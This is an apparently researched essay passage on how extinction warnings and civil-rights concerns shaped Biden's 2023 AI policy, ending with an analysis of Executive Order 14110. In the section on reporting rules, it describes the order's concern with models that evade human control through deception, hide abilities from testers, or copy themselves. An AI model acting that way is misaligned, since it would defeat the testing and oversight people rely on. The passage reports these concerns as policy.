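### Which meeting did he mean?

Biden did not name the scientists or give a date, and none of his known meetings on AI before June fits his description. He met his science council in the State Dining Room on 4 April, according to the editorial note beneath his remarks that day, and the council had about 30 members. Kane (2023) recorded in *Pool Reports of May 4, 2023* that he met company chiefs in the Roosevelt Room that day, but there were only four of them. Prabhakar demonstrated ChatGPT in the Oval Office, but with her own colleagues, and she did not mention any visiting scientists. The San Francisco meeting had eight experts but had not yet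 happened.

Biden's later statements don't settle the matter. On 8 June he recalled convening about 13 leaders in AI, and in September he said he had met 10 or 12. *Remarks by President Biden on Seizing the Opportunities and Managing the Risks* (Biden, 2023), from 20 June, lists his earlier meetings on AI with the science council, "some of America's top minds" and the company chiefs, but mentions no separate meeting in the Oval Office. The "top minds" could be the eight scientists, or Biden could have been describing the council.

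The meeting remains unidentified. The White House does not announce everyone who visits the Oval Office, so Biden may have met eight scientists there privately, or he may have combined several conversations in his memory. Either way, somebody had probably told him that experts feared AI might surpass human thinking. But eight eminent scientists explaining this in person would have influenced him more than an aide summarizing the news.

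### The statement of 30 May

Two days before the speech, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

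More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement when Roose (2023) reported it in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed it.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was short so that experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could all support it. It was too short to explain how AI might cause extinction. It also did not mention machines overtaking human thinking or planning, so Biden did not take his words at the academy from its text. He could have picked up the idea from news coverage of the statement.

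### What the White House told reporters

Reporters had already raised extinction at the White House two months earlier. In late March, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter that warned of an "out-of-control race" to build powerful digital minds and called for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. On 30 March a reporter asked Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, whether the government would regulate AI as the signatories wanted. According to the American Presidency Project's transcript, she replied that the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already addressed a number of the challenges in the letter, and that officials were working on a common federal approach.

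According to Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted an AI expert to White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre. The expert, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group concerned about superintelligent AI, had predicted that without an indefinite pause in AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die". Doocy asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this "does not sound good", and she and others in the room laughed. When he asked whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she said the administration was taking the subject "very seriously" but did not say whether Biden was worried.

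The laughter was partly a response to Doocy's deadpan delivery, so it is weak evidence that officials dismissed the danger. Jean-Pierre's reliance on the Blueprint is better evidence of the state of policy. The signatories had asked what to do about AI that its own creators could not control. She answered with principles written mainly to protect people from automated systems already in use, apparently because the press office had nothing more relevant to cite.

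On 30 May a reporter asked Jean-Pierre whether Biden agreed with the new extinction statement. She replied that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that the country first had to reduce its risks, but she did not say whether Biden agreed. The briefing is also in the American Presidency Project's archive. She attributed the statement to "Elon Musk and CEOs". Musk had signed the March letter but is not among the leading signatories of the May statement, so she probably confused the two.

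The next day a reporter asked John Kirby, the spokesman for the National Security Council, whether the council took the warning seriously. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and National Security Council Coordinator* (2023), Kirby said that the council, Jake Sullivan and Biden had taken AI's promise and challenges seriously since coming into office. He ended by saying, "we're taking this extremely seriously".

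Kirby's answer makes it very likely that some national security staff knew about the statement before Biden spoke at the academy the following morning, but it doesn't establish that they had discussed it with him. Kirby also avoided saying whether he found extinction plausible, and by "this" he could have meant AI in general.

### The company chiefs on 4 May

Altman and Amodei attended a White House meeting on 4 May, less than four weeks before the extinction statement appeared. The day before the meeting, Hinton told a conference that humanity's survival was in danger when "smart things can outsmart us", according to an Associated Press report that Fortune published. Officials said the meeting would deal with near-term and long-term risks.

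Others in the field objected to Hinton's emphasis. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, accused him of skipping over discrimination, hateful language and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, said that talk of extinction harmed practical policy work. Biden's staff were preparing for the meeting while people in the field argued publicly over whether catastrophe deserved any attention.

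*Biden meets Microsoft, Google CEOs on AI dangers* (Bose and Shepardson) reports that Harris hosted the meeting, which lasted about two hours. It began at 11:45 a.m., and at 12:57 p.m. Kane passed on a White House notice that Biden had dropped by, so he came within the first 72 minutes, but the length of his visit is unknown. *Biden says artificial intelligence scientists worried about tech overtaking human thinking* (Musto, 2023) quotes a video in which Biden told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". In a milder written message about the visit, he said he had stopped in to talk about innovating responsibly and protecting people's rights and safety, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology’s Risks*.

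The White House reported in its readout that Biden and Harris stressed AI's "current and potential risks", including those to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. Officials and executives also discussed how open companies should be about their systems, how to test them, and how to protect them from attackers. The readout contains nothing about extinction or loss of control. The phrase "potential risks" is too broad to be evidence that anyone mentioned either, though it could cover both.

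Roose reported that Hassabis had also met Biden in May with Altman and Amodei. But the readout and Kane's report both list Google's Sundar Pichai, not Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory. Pichai and the fourth executive, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, are not among the statement's leading signatories.

Altman and Amodei may well have raised the risk of catastrophe at the White House meeting. Hendrycks said that before the statement, some industry leaders had expressed their fears only in private, and the closed meeting would have let them do that. Later in May, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". But before the meeting, he had told reporters that AI was a challenge he was "sure we can handle".

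Someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously may still choose to talk to politicians about something else. Bengio told the Associated Press on 3 May that his main concern was the use of AI to destabilize democracies, carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation. Tristan Harris made a similar choice when he spoke to Biden about truth and trust in June. If Altman or Amodei raised extinction on 4 May, Biden may not have been in the room.

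Jean-Pierre told reporters that day that Biden "has been extensively briefed on ChatGPT and knows how it works", according to PBS's *White House holds news briefing as Biden plans to meet with Congress*. She did not say whether the briefings had covered the systems that might follow ChatGPT, which worried Hinton.

### Biden's news conference with Rishi Sunak

Biden certainly knew about the extinction warning by 8 June, when it came up twice at his news conference with Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister. Sunak opened by recalling that the pioneers of AI had warned the world the week before. Laura Barrón-López of PBS then asked Sunak about the letter from AI leaders on the threat to humanity, and called climate change "another existential threat".

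Later in the same exchange with reporters, Biden said that "the very architects" of AI were "very concerned about it getting out of hand" (*The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, 2023). He added that some industry leaders worried that a machine might begin to think for itself, which he admitted sounded like science fiction. He said AI might cure cancer, but also had "the potential to do great damage if it's not controlled".

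Biden came closer here to describing loss of control than he had at the academy, but he was asking Britain to lead international talks on AI, so by "controlled" he may have meant "regulated". The first remedy he named was "watermarks on everything" that AI produces, so that people would know where it came from. Watermarks can help people recognize a deepfake, but they would not restrain a machine with goals of its own. Biden either moved quickly from one worry to another or did not clearly separate them. *US looking to UK to lead the effort on AI regulation talks* (2023), the Press Association account published by LBC, included the alarming phrases but not the watermarks, so readers could easily have thought he was more focused on catastrophe than he was.

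Biden said he had heard the architects' concerns when he convened about 13 of them. If he meant the 4 May meeting, his remark is the best evidence that somebody raised loss of control there. The White House listed 14 participants besides Biden, but ten were officials, so he may have remembered the group's size but not who was in it. He could equally have meant the unidentified scientists.

Sunak may have influenced Biden too. He was preparing to host the first global summit on AI safety, and he said the two had "a very good conversation" about AI's risks at the Group of Seven summit in Hiroshima in May. He did not say whether they had talked about extinction. But near the end of the news conference, Biden called global warming the "single most consequential threat to humanity".

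### Other signatories who could reach Biden

Another signatory, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, sat on Biden's science council. His signature doesn't mean that he raised extinction with the president. The danger he brought up at the council's public session in 2024 was the misuse of synthetic DNA.

On 19 June, the day before the San Francisco meeting, Biden attended a fundraiser at the home of Kevin Scott and his wife in Los Gatos, California, according to a press pool report archived by the American Presidency Project (2023). Scott was Microsoft's chief technology officer and had signed the extinction statement. Biden's *Remarks at a Campaign Reception in Los Gatos, California* (2023) covered abortion, gun violence and inflation, among other subjects. The official index of his remarks has no entry for artificial intelligence, but Scott could have spoken to him privately.

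Amodei saw Biden again on 21 July, when the companies announced their voluntary commitments. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also lists Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection, another signatory, among the executives Biden mentioned that day. Biden therefore had repeated contact with people who had publicly called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. None of these occasions was meant for a long discussion of that risk, and executives had commercial reasons to use a few minutes with the president to discuss something else.

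### The film at Camp David

Sometime after mid-July, Biden and Reed watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The villain is a rogue AI called the Entity. Two days after Biden signed the executive order, *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* (Hagy and Jones, 2023) reported that the film had helped inspire it.

Reed had said much less. He told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The remark implies that Biden was already concerned, and Reed did not connect the film to any part of the order. Hagy and Jones themselves noted that the order had been in preparation for months and that nobody had established when Biden saw the film.

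The dates make the headline even less convincing. When the film premiered on 12 July, Biden had already spoken about scientists' fears, both in Colorado and at his news conference with Sunak, and senior officials were planning federal action.

Headline writers had an obvious reason to go further than Reed, because a story about Tom Cruise is more interesting than one about meetings between departments. The "if" in Reed's sentence is also easy to drop. Reed's other examples of what had alarmed Biden were mainly fakes, and none involved a machine that escaped human control.

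The film may still have made the idea of losing control of AI more vivid to Biden. It also gave him and Reed an occasion to talk about it, though Reed did not describe any such conversation. A thriller could show Biden what people feared, but not how likely it was or what the government could do about it.

### General danger, weapons and loss of control

Many of Biden's other warnings in 2023 were too general to trace to any adviser. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he planned to discuss AI's risks to individuals, society and national security with his science council on 4 April. That day, before the council members had spoken to him in private, he told a reporter that AI could be dangerous.

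On 4 May Biden told executives about "enormous danger". He sounded more alarmed than in April, but he was speaking to the executives, not repeating what they had told him. His opening remarks in San Francisco in June and his warning of a "profound risk" in September were just as broad. After six months of briefings, he could have meant weapons, discrimination, deepfakes or all three.

The White House was no more specific about catastrophe around the signing. At the ceremony on 30 October, Harris spoke of a duty to protect the public from "potential harm" (*Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment*).

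Biden referred to weapons twice in June, both times in the context of armies and governments. He told the Air Force graduates that AI and other new technologies could change the character of conflict. A week later, appearing with Sunak, he recalled telling Xi Jinping that the United States was withholding certain technologies because China used them for "weapons of mass destruction" and intelligence. His national security staff had made a similar argument for restricting chip exports.

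The Cabinet member's question to ChatGPT about making a bioweapon reflected a different fear, that individuals would misuse AI. Prabhakar and Buchanan both considered this danger serious, so Biden probably heard about it from his staff, though his June remarks are not evidence that he did.

Biden made his most explicit remarks about machines surpassing people or escaping their control on 1 and 8 June, within ten days of the extinction statement. The timing suggests that the public warning helped bring the subject to his attention, although he attributed the fear to people he had met. He did not use the word "extinction" on either occasion.

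## How did civil-rights harms stay on the president's agenda?

When fears of extinction reached the White House in the spring of 2023, officials had already been working on civil-rights harms for about eighteen months. The science office, OSTP, announced in October 2021 that it would write a bill of rights for AI, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022). OSTP published the document on 4 October 2022, about eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When Biden began holding meetings on AI the next spring, his staff had a finished policy on discrimination to put in his remarks.

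### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Alondra Nelson, a scholar of science and technology, led the work. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy*, she was OSTP's principal deputy director for science and society from 2021 to 2023 and, for a time, its acting director. Reed probably supervised the project, since a deputy chief of staff for policy would normally review such a White House document, but his role is much less well documented than hers.

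Nelson later said in BigDATAwire that public concern was rising because AI had already hurt people. Police had arrested parents after false facial recognition matches, flawed insurance algorithms had led to unequal medical care, and people had lost homes and jobs because of biased systems. Her team spent a year collecting views from technology experts, industry leaders and high school students.

White House OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* has five principles:

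- **Safe and effective systems:** Developers should test a system before people use it and monitor it afterward. They should be prepared to withdraw it or not to release it at all.
- **Protection from algorithmic discrimination:** Designers should use representative data, test for unequal results, and guard against proxies, which are details such as a ZIP code that can stand in for race.
- **Data privacy:** Organizations should collect only the data they need and ask permission in plain language. They should not continuously monitor people at work, at school or in housing where this could limit their opportunities.
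- **Notice and explanation:** People should know when an automated system affects them and why it produced its result.
- **Human alternatives:** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach someone who can quickly correct a mistake.

The principles apply to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services, including a crude formula for cutting off disability benefits. People who worry about catastrophe usually start from how capable a system is, so they would ignore that formula and concentrate on the most advanced models. The first principle, that developers should not endanger "the safety of your community", could cover a model that helps someone make a weapon, but the main examples were patient care, hiring and credit.

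According to TIME's *Alondra Nelson*, nobody could enforce the 73-page Blueprint, but Nelson hoped it would spur Congress to pass a law. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House’s blueprint* counted at least a dozen agencies that had used their own powers to issue some binding guidance on automated systems in the industries they regulate. It also criticized the Blueprint for relying on companies to police themselves, even though they generally profit from keeping their systems opaque.

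### The exception for the police

The Blueprint was weakest on policing, even though wrongful arrests were one of the reasons for writing it. Brookings called its exception for law enforcement perhaps its greatest limitation, and noted that it also covered federal forces such as the Capitol police, airport security and border officers. Another Brookings article, *The AI Bill of Rights makes uneven progress on algorithmic protections*, found that most police uses of AI had received too little attention.

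Advocates disagreed about the Blueprint. The American Civil Liberties Union praised it on the day of its release but asked for "no loopholes or carve-outs" for the police or national security agencies. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project rejected it outright, calling it a plan for "normalizing and accelerating AI surveillance", Gizmodo reported. His group complained that it endorsed police use of AI while advocates were calling for bans. More than a dozen cities, including Boston and Portland, had already banned public use of systems such as facial recognition.

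Cahn's criticism goes somewhat too far, because the Blueprint's principles call for close oversight of surveillance technology and for human review of high-risk decisions in criminal justice. But someone in Robert Williams's position needs protection from the police above all. The Blueprint, which Biden cited as his answer to bias, did least about the harm Joy Buolamwini stressed when she met him.

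### The order of February 2023

On 16 February 2023, about a month before Prabhakar showed him ChatGPT, Biden signed Executive Order 14091, the *Executive Order on Further Advancing Racial Equity and Support for Underserved Communities* (White House, 2023). Most of it concerns subjects such as housing, rural development and government contracts, and only a few lines deal with AI. The order aims to "root out bias in the design and use of new technologies" and requires agencies that build, buy or use AI to do so in a way that advances equity, as far as existing law allows.

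Two other provisions are weaker. Agencies must "consider opportunities" to consult their civil-rights offices before making decisions about AI, and to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination. The binding order took its definition of algorithmic discrimination almost word for word from the nonbinding Blueprint and added people with limited English to the groups it covers.

The order also created a routine that could keep officials working on the subject without the president's attention. It gave 23 agencies 30 days to make sure they had equity teams, and required them to publish a plan every year. A White House committee under the domestic policy adviser would coordinate the work. People who wanted action on discrimination therefore had officials they could contact in almost every department.

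The routine may have produced little. Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, welcomed the order in *A New Executive Order Ties Equity in AI to a Broader Civil Rights Agenda* (2023), but warned that agencies lacked the staff and money to carry it out and had no agreed way to judge whether a system advanced equity. Stanford researchers had found that agencies were failing to meet basic transparency requirements in earlier AI policies.

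### What Biden said before the private discussions

Biden cited one or both documents in his opening remarks at three meetings on AI in 2023. He cited the Blueprint to his science council on 4 April and both documents in San Francisco on 20 June. On 21 July he cited both again to the executives who had made voluntary commitments (*Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

The wording barely changed from one meeting to the next, which suggests that speechwriters were reusing a standard passage. The repetition is good evidence that the White House wanted discrimination on the agenda, but weaker evidence that Biden himself was thinking about it. He left out the word "Blueprint" each time, so a listener could easily have assumed that the AI Bill of Rights had legal force.

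Even a standard passage could have some effect, because Biden read it shortly before private discussions and his guests therefore knew that he considered bias a proper subject for the meeting. He also kept using it after the extinction statement of 30 May. If fear of future AI had pushed discrimination aside, the change should have appeared in these remarks before most other places.

### The vice president's meeting in July

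Harris met ten leaders of consumer, labor and civil-rights groups in July 2023. According to the White House readout, Prabhakar attended with Neera Tanden, the domestic policy adviser, and Jen Klein, director of the Gender Policy Council.

Four of the guests worked mainly to fight discrimination. Maya Wiley led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Janet Murguía led the Latino civil-rights organization UnidosUS, Lisa Rice led the National Fair Housing Alliance, and Susan Henderson led a legal group for people with disabilities. Liz Shuler was president of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, and Jo Ann Jenkins ran AARP, which represents older Americans. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and Harlan Yu of Upturn specialized in technology and rights. Mary Anne Franks headed the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns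 against the sharing of intimate images without consent. Sneha Revanur had founded Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with AI.

The guests described older people whom scammers had targeted with AI, women who had lost job interviews because of a biased algorithm, and warehouse workers whose automated trackers pushed them to skip breaks and work dangerously fast. The scams relied on AI-made deception, so Harris heard about fakes from groups that usually campaign for equal treatment or workers' rights. The readout contains no example from policing, although several of the guests' organizations had worked on it.

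Officials and guests agreed that more work was "urgently needed" on safeguards consistent with the Blueprint, but the meeting produced no deadline, new rule or commitment to make the Blueprint binding. Harris rejected the "false choice" between innovation and protecting the public, which did not commit her to any specific action.

### Did these leaders have less access to Biden?

Biden met scientists, company chiefs and the San Francisco experts in person, while the leaders of these ten organizations met his vice president. This may suggest that the White House considered the organizations less important. The contrast is clearest with the companies, whose chief executives Biden saw in May and whose commitments he announced beside company leaders in July.

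Harris also hosted the May meeting with the chief executives, and Biden only dropped in, so the comparison is less damaging than it looks. She seems to have handled much of the administration's outside contact on AI. Biden knew she had met civil society leaders, because he told the companies on 21 July that she had done so "to hear their concerns". Prabhakar and Tanden could have told him more about it.

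Biden also heard some of these concerns directly. Buolamwini raised facial recognition with him in June, and Boak and O'Brien reported that he questioned civil society advocates at several gatherings. He told the San Francisco group, "This is important. Take as long as you need." Leaders such as Shuler and Wiley may also have mentioned AI when they dealt with the White House on other business. Biden seems to have heard about discrimination in person mostly from individual experts, while the organizations with millions of members made their case to Harris and the staff.

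### The campaign for a binding Blueprint

Several of the groups that met Harris soon asked for much more than the readout had offered. On 3 August the Center for American Progress (2023), a liberal think tank, wrote to Biden and Harris with eight other organizations, including CDT, the NAACP, UnidosUS and the Leadership Conference. They asked Biden to make the Blueprint binding on federal agencies, contractors and grant recipients. Under their proposal, agencies would have to submit plans within 90 days, carry them out within a year, and stop using any system that didn't comply.

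The groups argued that the government shouldn't buy biased systems because they are defective. This argument appealed to officials who cared more about waste than about racial equity. It also avoided the limits on the president's power over private companies, because he can decide what the government buys and uses.

The letter cited "The White House Already Knows How to Make AI Safer", a July article in Wired by Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former official who had helped write the Blueprint. Former officials like him could tell their successors that the principles were practical, because they had spent a year working out the details.

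The ACLU wrote to Harris on the same day. Its *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023) reported that 99 percent of Fortune 500 companies used automated systems in hiring, and that police had wrongly arrested at least five Black men after false facial recognition matches. The ACLU asked Biden to direct agencies to enforce existing civil-rights laws against discriminatory AI, and to end uses that posed an especially high risk.

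Both letters demanded that police and national security agencies follow the same rules as everyone else. The ACLU warned that the public knew almost nothing about how intelligence agencies used AI to choose whom to watch or place on a watchlist. The demand for the same rules was probably the hardest for Biden to accept, because it would have restricted agencies whose help he wanted against foreign threats.

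The campaign grew quickly. On 5 September the Center for American Progress (2023) sent a second letter with more than 60 signatories, including large unions and groups representing women, Muslims and people with disabilities. The signatories said it would not be enough to mention the Blueprint in budget-office guidance or to have agencies assess their systems under NIST's voluntary risk framework. On 12 October more than two dozen Democratic members of Congress also asked Biden to make the principles binding, according to Orrick's *Congressional Democrats urge White House to make AI principles mandatory* (2023). Upturn's *Letter to the Biden-Harris Administration on their forthcoming AI Executive Order* asked for tests for discrimination and a search for fairer alternatives.

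The September letter was addressed to the president, which doesn't show that he read it, but it also went to Reed, Zients, Prabhakar, Sullivan and Tanden, who were among the people most likely to discuss the order with him. ReNika Moore of the ACLU told Boak and O'Brien that her organization had also met with the White House. The groups were important Democratic allies, and an election was a year away, so Biden's aides had political as well as moral reasons to listen. In October, Biden named the Blueprint and the February order among the foundations of his larger AI order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The ACLU still found the new order's limits on police use insufficient.

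### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics of the extinction statement feared it would draw attention away from people AI was already hurting. Officials have limited time, and a warning about human extinction is more dramatic than a rejected rental application. The warning also suggests different remedies, such as tests of future models, which would not help a tenant who needs an agency to enforce the law now. Critics writing in Noema added that a rogue superintelligence was unlikely, and that researchers could reduce even that risk by working on present problems.

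Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who had helped collect signatures for the statement, said they heard this objection most often. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) argued that people should discuss present harms as well as the doomsday risks. They also rejected the suspicion that the statement was an industry ploy, because most of the signatories were academics who did not work for companies.

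The events of 2023 give the reply some support. Biden kept citing the Blueprint after the statement appeared, Harris met the civil-rights leaders about six weeks later, and the voluntary commitments covered both bias and national security. Public alarm about AI may have helped the civil-rights groups by creating pressure for an executive order that they could try to shape. Civil-rights harms could still have lost attention in ways the public record doesn't show. For example, a memo on tenant screening might never have reached Biden.

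The two causes can also share remedies. Independent testing before release could reveal both a biased model and a dangerous one. The causes conflict more over national security agencies, which would lead much of the work against AI-assisted weapons but which civil-rights groups wanted to restrain. The August and September letters asked for binding rules on harms that were "occurring now", in the ACLU's words. They did not mention extinction or attack people who feared it.

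### Harris redefines "existential"

Harris took up that argument in London on 1 November, two days after Biden signed the October order and a day before she joined Rishi Sunak's summit on AI safety. *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. She said these threats, often called existential because they could endanger humanity, demanded global action.

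Vice President Harris then turned to threats that "to many people, also feel existential". Her examples were an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She asked rhetorically whether each was existential for the person or family affected, and asked the same about democracy when people can't tell fact from fiction. The headline of MacAskill and Coulter (2023), *US Vice President Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum' of AI risks*, comes from her conclusion that AI safety must cover every level of harm.

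Harris's speech was politically effective. Sunak's summit was about safety, and she used that word to argue that the summit should also address discrimination and deepfakes. She was right that a catastrophe for one family deserves a government's attention even if it harms no one else.

Harris used "existential" in two senses, one for the harm to a family whose father is wrongly imprisoned and the other for threats to humanity's survival. A court can free the father, but extinction would be permanent. A government can reasonably work on both problems, but using the same word for them doesn't help it decide how much to spend on each. Harris was also imprecise about the larger danger. The weapons she described "could endanger the lives of millions", which would be a catastrophe but not extinction, and she did not mention loss of human control.

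Two of Harris's four additional examples involved deception, so her speech gave fakes as much space as automated decisions about health care and policing. The examples resemble what the July guests had told her or worked on, particularly Franks's campaign against intimate images, though Harris could have taken them from many other sources. She repeatedly spoke for Biden too, saying "President Biden and I", but he does not appear to have used "existential" this way.

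## What does the October 2023 executive order show about whose concerns prevailed?

Boak and O'Brien reported that Biden's last review of the executive order with his aides, four days before the signing, ran 70 minutes instead of 30. The extra time suggests he cared about the contents, though the aides could also have needed it to settle a disagreement. Nobody who was there seems to have said publicly which provisions he questioned or changed.

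The order is public, and it is the fullest evidence of what the year's advice produced. But many departments had requests to make, so a provision on tenant screening shows that somebody in the government wanted one, not that anyone had briefed Biden on the subject. A president also has much more legal power over some AI risks than over others, so a weak provision may reflect limited legal authority rather than a lack of interest.

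### Reporting rules for the most powerful models

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) placed its strictest duties on companies building "dual-use foundation models". Such a model learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means it finds patterns without people labeling the data first. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and is useful for many purposes. It also performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

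Examples of such tasks are making it much easier for non-experts to produce or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software weaknesses against many targets, and evading "human control or oversight" through deception or concealment. A model counts even if it has safeguards, so a chatbot that could explain how to make a dangerous virus would still count if its developer had trained it to refuse.

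The clause on human control is the closest the order comes to the fear Biden described in June, when he said scientists worried that AI could overtake human thinking. A model that hid its abilities from the people testing it would fit the clause. But the clause is only one example in a definition, and the words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the order. The only other provision that deals directly with this danger required companies to report any tests of whether a model could copy itself or spread. The voluntary commitments of July had already covered self-copying, so that requirement may have come from negotiations with the companies rather than from a warning to the president.

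The secretary of commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act. Companies would have to describe:

- the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held each model's weights, and how the company guarded them;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done about any problems.

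The standards institute NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for these tests. In the meantime, companies had to report any tests they had already done on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, and on using software tools to influence events.

The order also set a simple rule for who had to report, based on the amount of computation used in training, until the Commerce Department wrote a better one. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report them too. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to train a model up to the main threshold.

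Computation is easy to measure, and Buchanan had argued since 2020 that it was the key to progress in AI. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because a small model can be more harmful than a large one. The order's lower threshold for biology partly corrects for this. In May, Anima Anandkumar had shown Biden's science council a model that learned from the genomes of viruses and bacteria. The lower threshold could cover a model like that if its developers used enough computing power.

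All of these were duties to inform the government. A company could report alarming test results and release the model anyway, because the order gave officials no power to stop it.

Biden also used government spending to reduce the risk of biological weapons. Prabhakar's office had 180 days to write a framework encouraging companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences. Within another 180 days, agencies that fund life-science research were to require the researchers they funded to buy from sellers that followed the framework. Sellers could still ignore it, but they would lose those researchers as customers.

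### Safeguards for the government's own AI

The order had a section on civil rights, which mostly directed departments to write guidance, plans and reports. The housing department had 180 days to explain how tenant screening based on criminal, eviction or credit records could break the law, and how the law applied to housing advertisements delivered by algorithms. The order's commands did not extend to independent regulators, so it only "encouraged" the agencies that oversee mortgage finance and consumer lending to consider requiring companies to check their lending models for bias. The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in automated hiring.

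The provisions on public benefits were more specific. The health department had 180 days to publish a plan for states and cities that use automated systems to run its benefit programs. The plan had to cover telling recipients about the systems, checking regularly for unjust denials, and letting people appeal to a human reviewer. The Agriculture Department had to write similar guidance for its own programs.

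The order gave the attorney general a year to send Biden a report on AI in criminal justice, covering sentencing, bail, parole, police surveillance and crime prediction. The report had to recommend safeguards and limits, but also identify where AI could make the police more efficient and accurate. The order bans no police technology and does not name facial recognition, although Joy Buolamwini had raised it with Biden in June. Biden separately directed agencies to use their civil-rights offices to prevent discrimination in federal programs, but exempted their civil and criminal enforcement powers.

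The strongest civil-rights provision is in a different part of the order, on the government's own use of AI. It gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, 150 days to issue guidance that included "required minimum risk-management practices" for any government AI that affects people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, agencies would have to:

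- consult the public and check the quality of the data;
- look for discrimination and reduce it;
- tell people when the government was using AI;
- keep monitoring a system after they started using it;
- let people who received an adverse decision take it to a human and seek a remedy.

OMB also had to name uses of AI that agencies should presume to affect rights or safety, and make agencies report publicly on whether they complied. Each agency would appoint a chief AI officer responsible for this. OMB issued the guidance in March 2024.

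The order names the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a source of these practices. Civil-rights groups had asked Biden to bind federal agencies to the Blueprint and had feared he would only mention it. By requiring practices drawn from it, he met a large part of their request. But the guidance did not apply to AI in national security systems. The order left those to a separate memorandum, which Reed and Sullivan had 270 days to prepare.

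### Labels that nobody had to use

Biden had made labeling a priority, but the order did not require any company to label anything. It set up a sequence of documents:

1. Within 240 days, the Commerce Department would report on methods for tracing where content came from, labeling AI-made content with watermarks or other marks, and detecting fakes. A watermark, as the order defines it, is information embedded in an image, recording or text that is typically difficult to remove.
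2. Within 180 days of that report, Commerce would write guidance on the existing tools.
3. Within another 180 days, OMB would tell agencies how to label and authenticate the government's own content.

Together these steps could take 600 days. That was also the latest deadline in the order, according to *By the Numbers* (2023) from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which Fei-Fei Li and Rob Reich helped lead.

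The last step would help people confirm that a video of the president came from the White House, but it would do little about a fake video from somewhere else unless people learned to distrust anything without an official mark. It would not help with the scam calls to older people that worried Biden. For those, the order encouraged the Federal Communications Commission, another independent regulator, to consider acting against unwanted calls that use AI.

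The Commerce report also had to cover ways of preventing AI from producing sexual images of children, or of real adults without their consent.

### The provisions side by side

| Worry | Main provision | Who had to act | Legal force | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Reports on training, security and tests | Companies building the largest models | Mandatory for companies, under the Defense Production Act | 90 days to start |
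| Civil-rights harms | Minimum practices for government AI | Federal agencies | Mandatory for agencies, except in national security systems | 150 days for the guidance |
| Civil-rights harms | Guidance on housing, benefits and hiring | Four departments | Officials had to publish it; existing law still bound landlords and employers | 180 to 365 days |
| AI-made deception | Report and guidance on labels and watermarks | Commerce Department and OMB | No duty on companies | 240 to 600 days |

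### Did the fear of catastrophe win?

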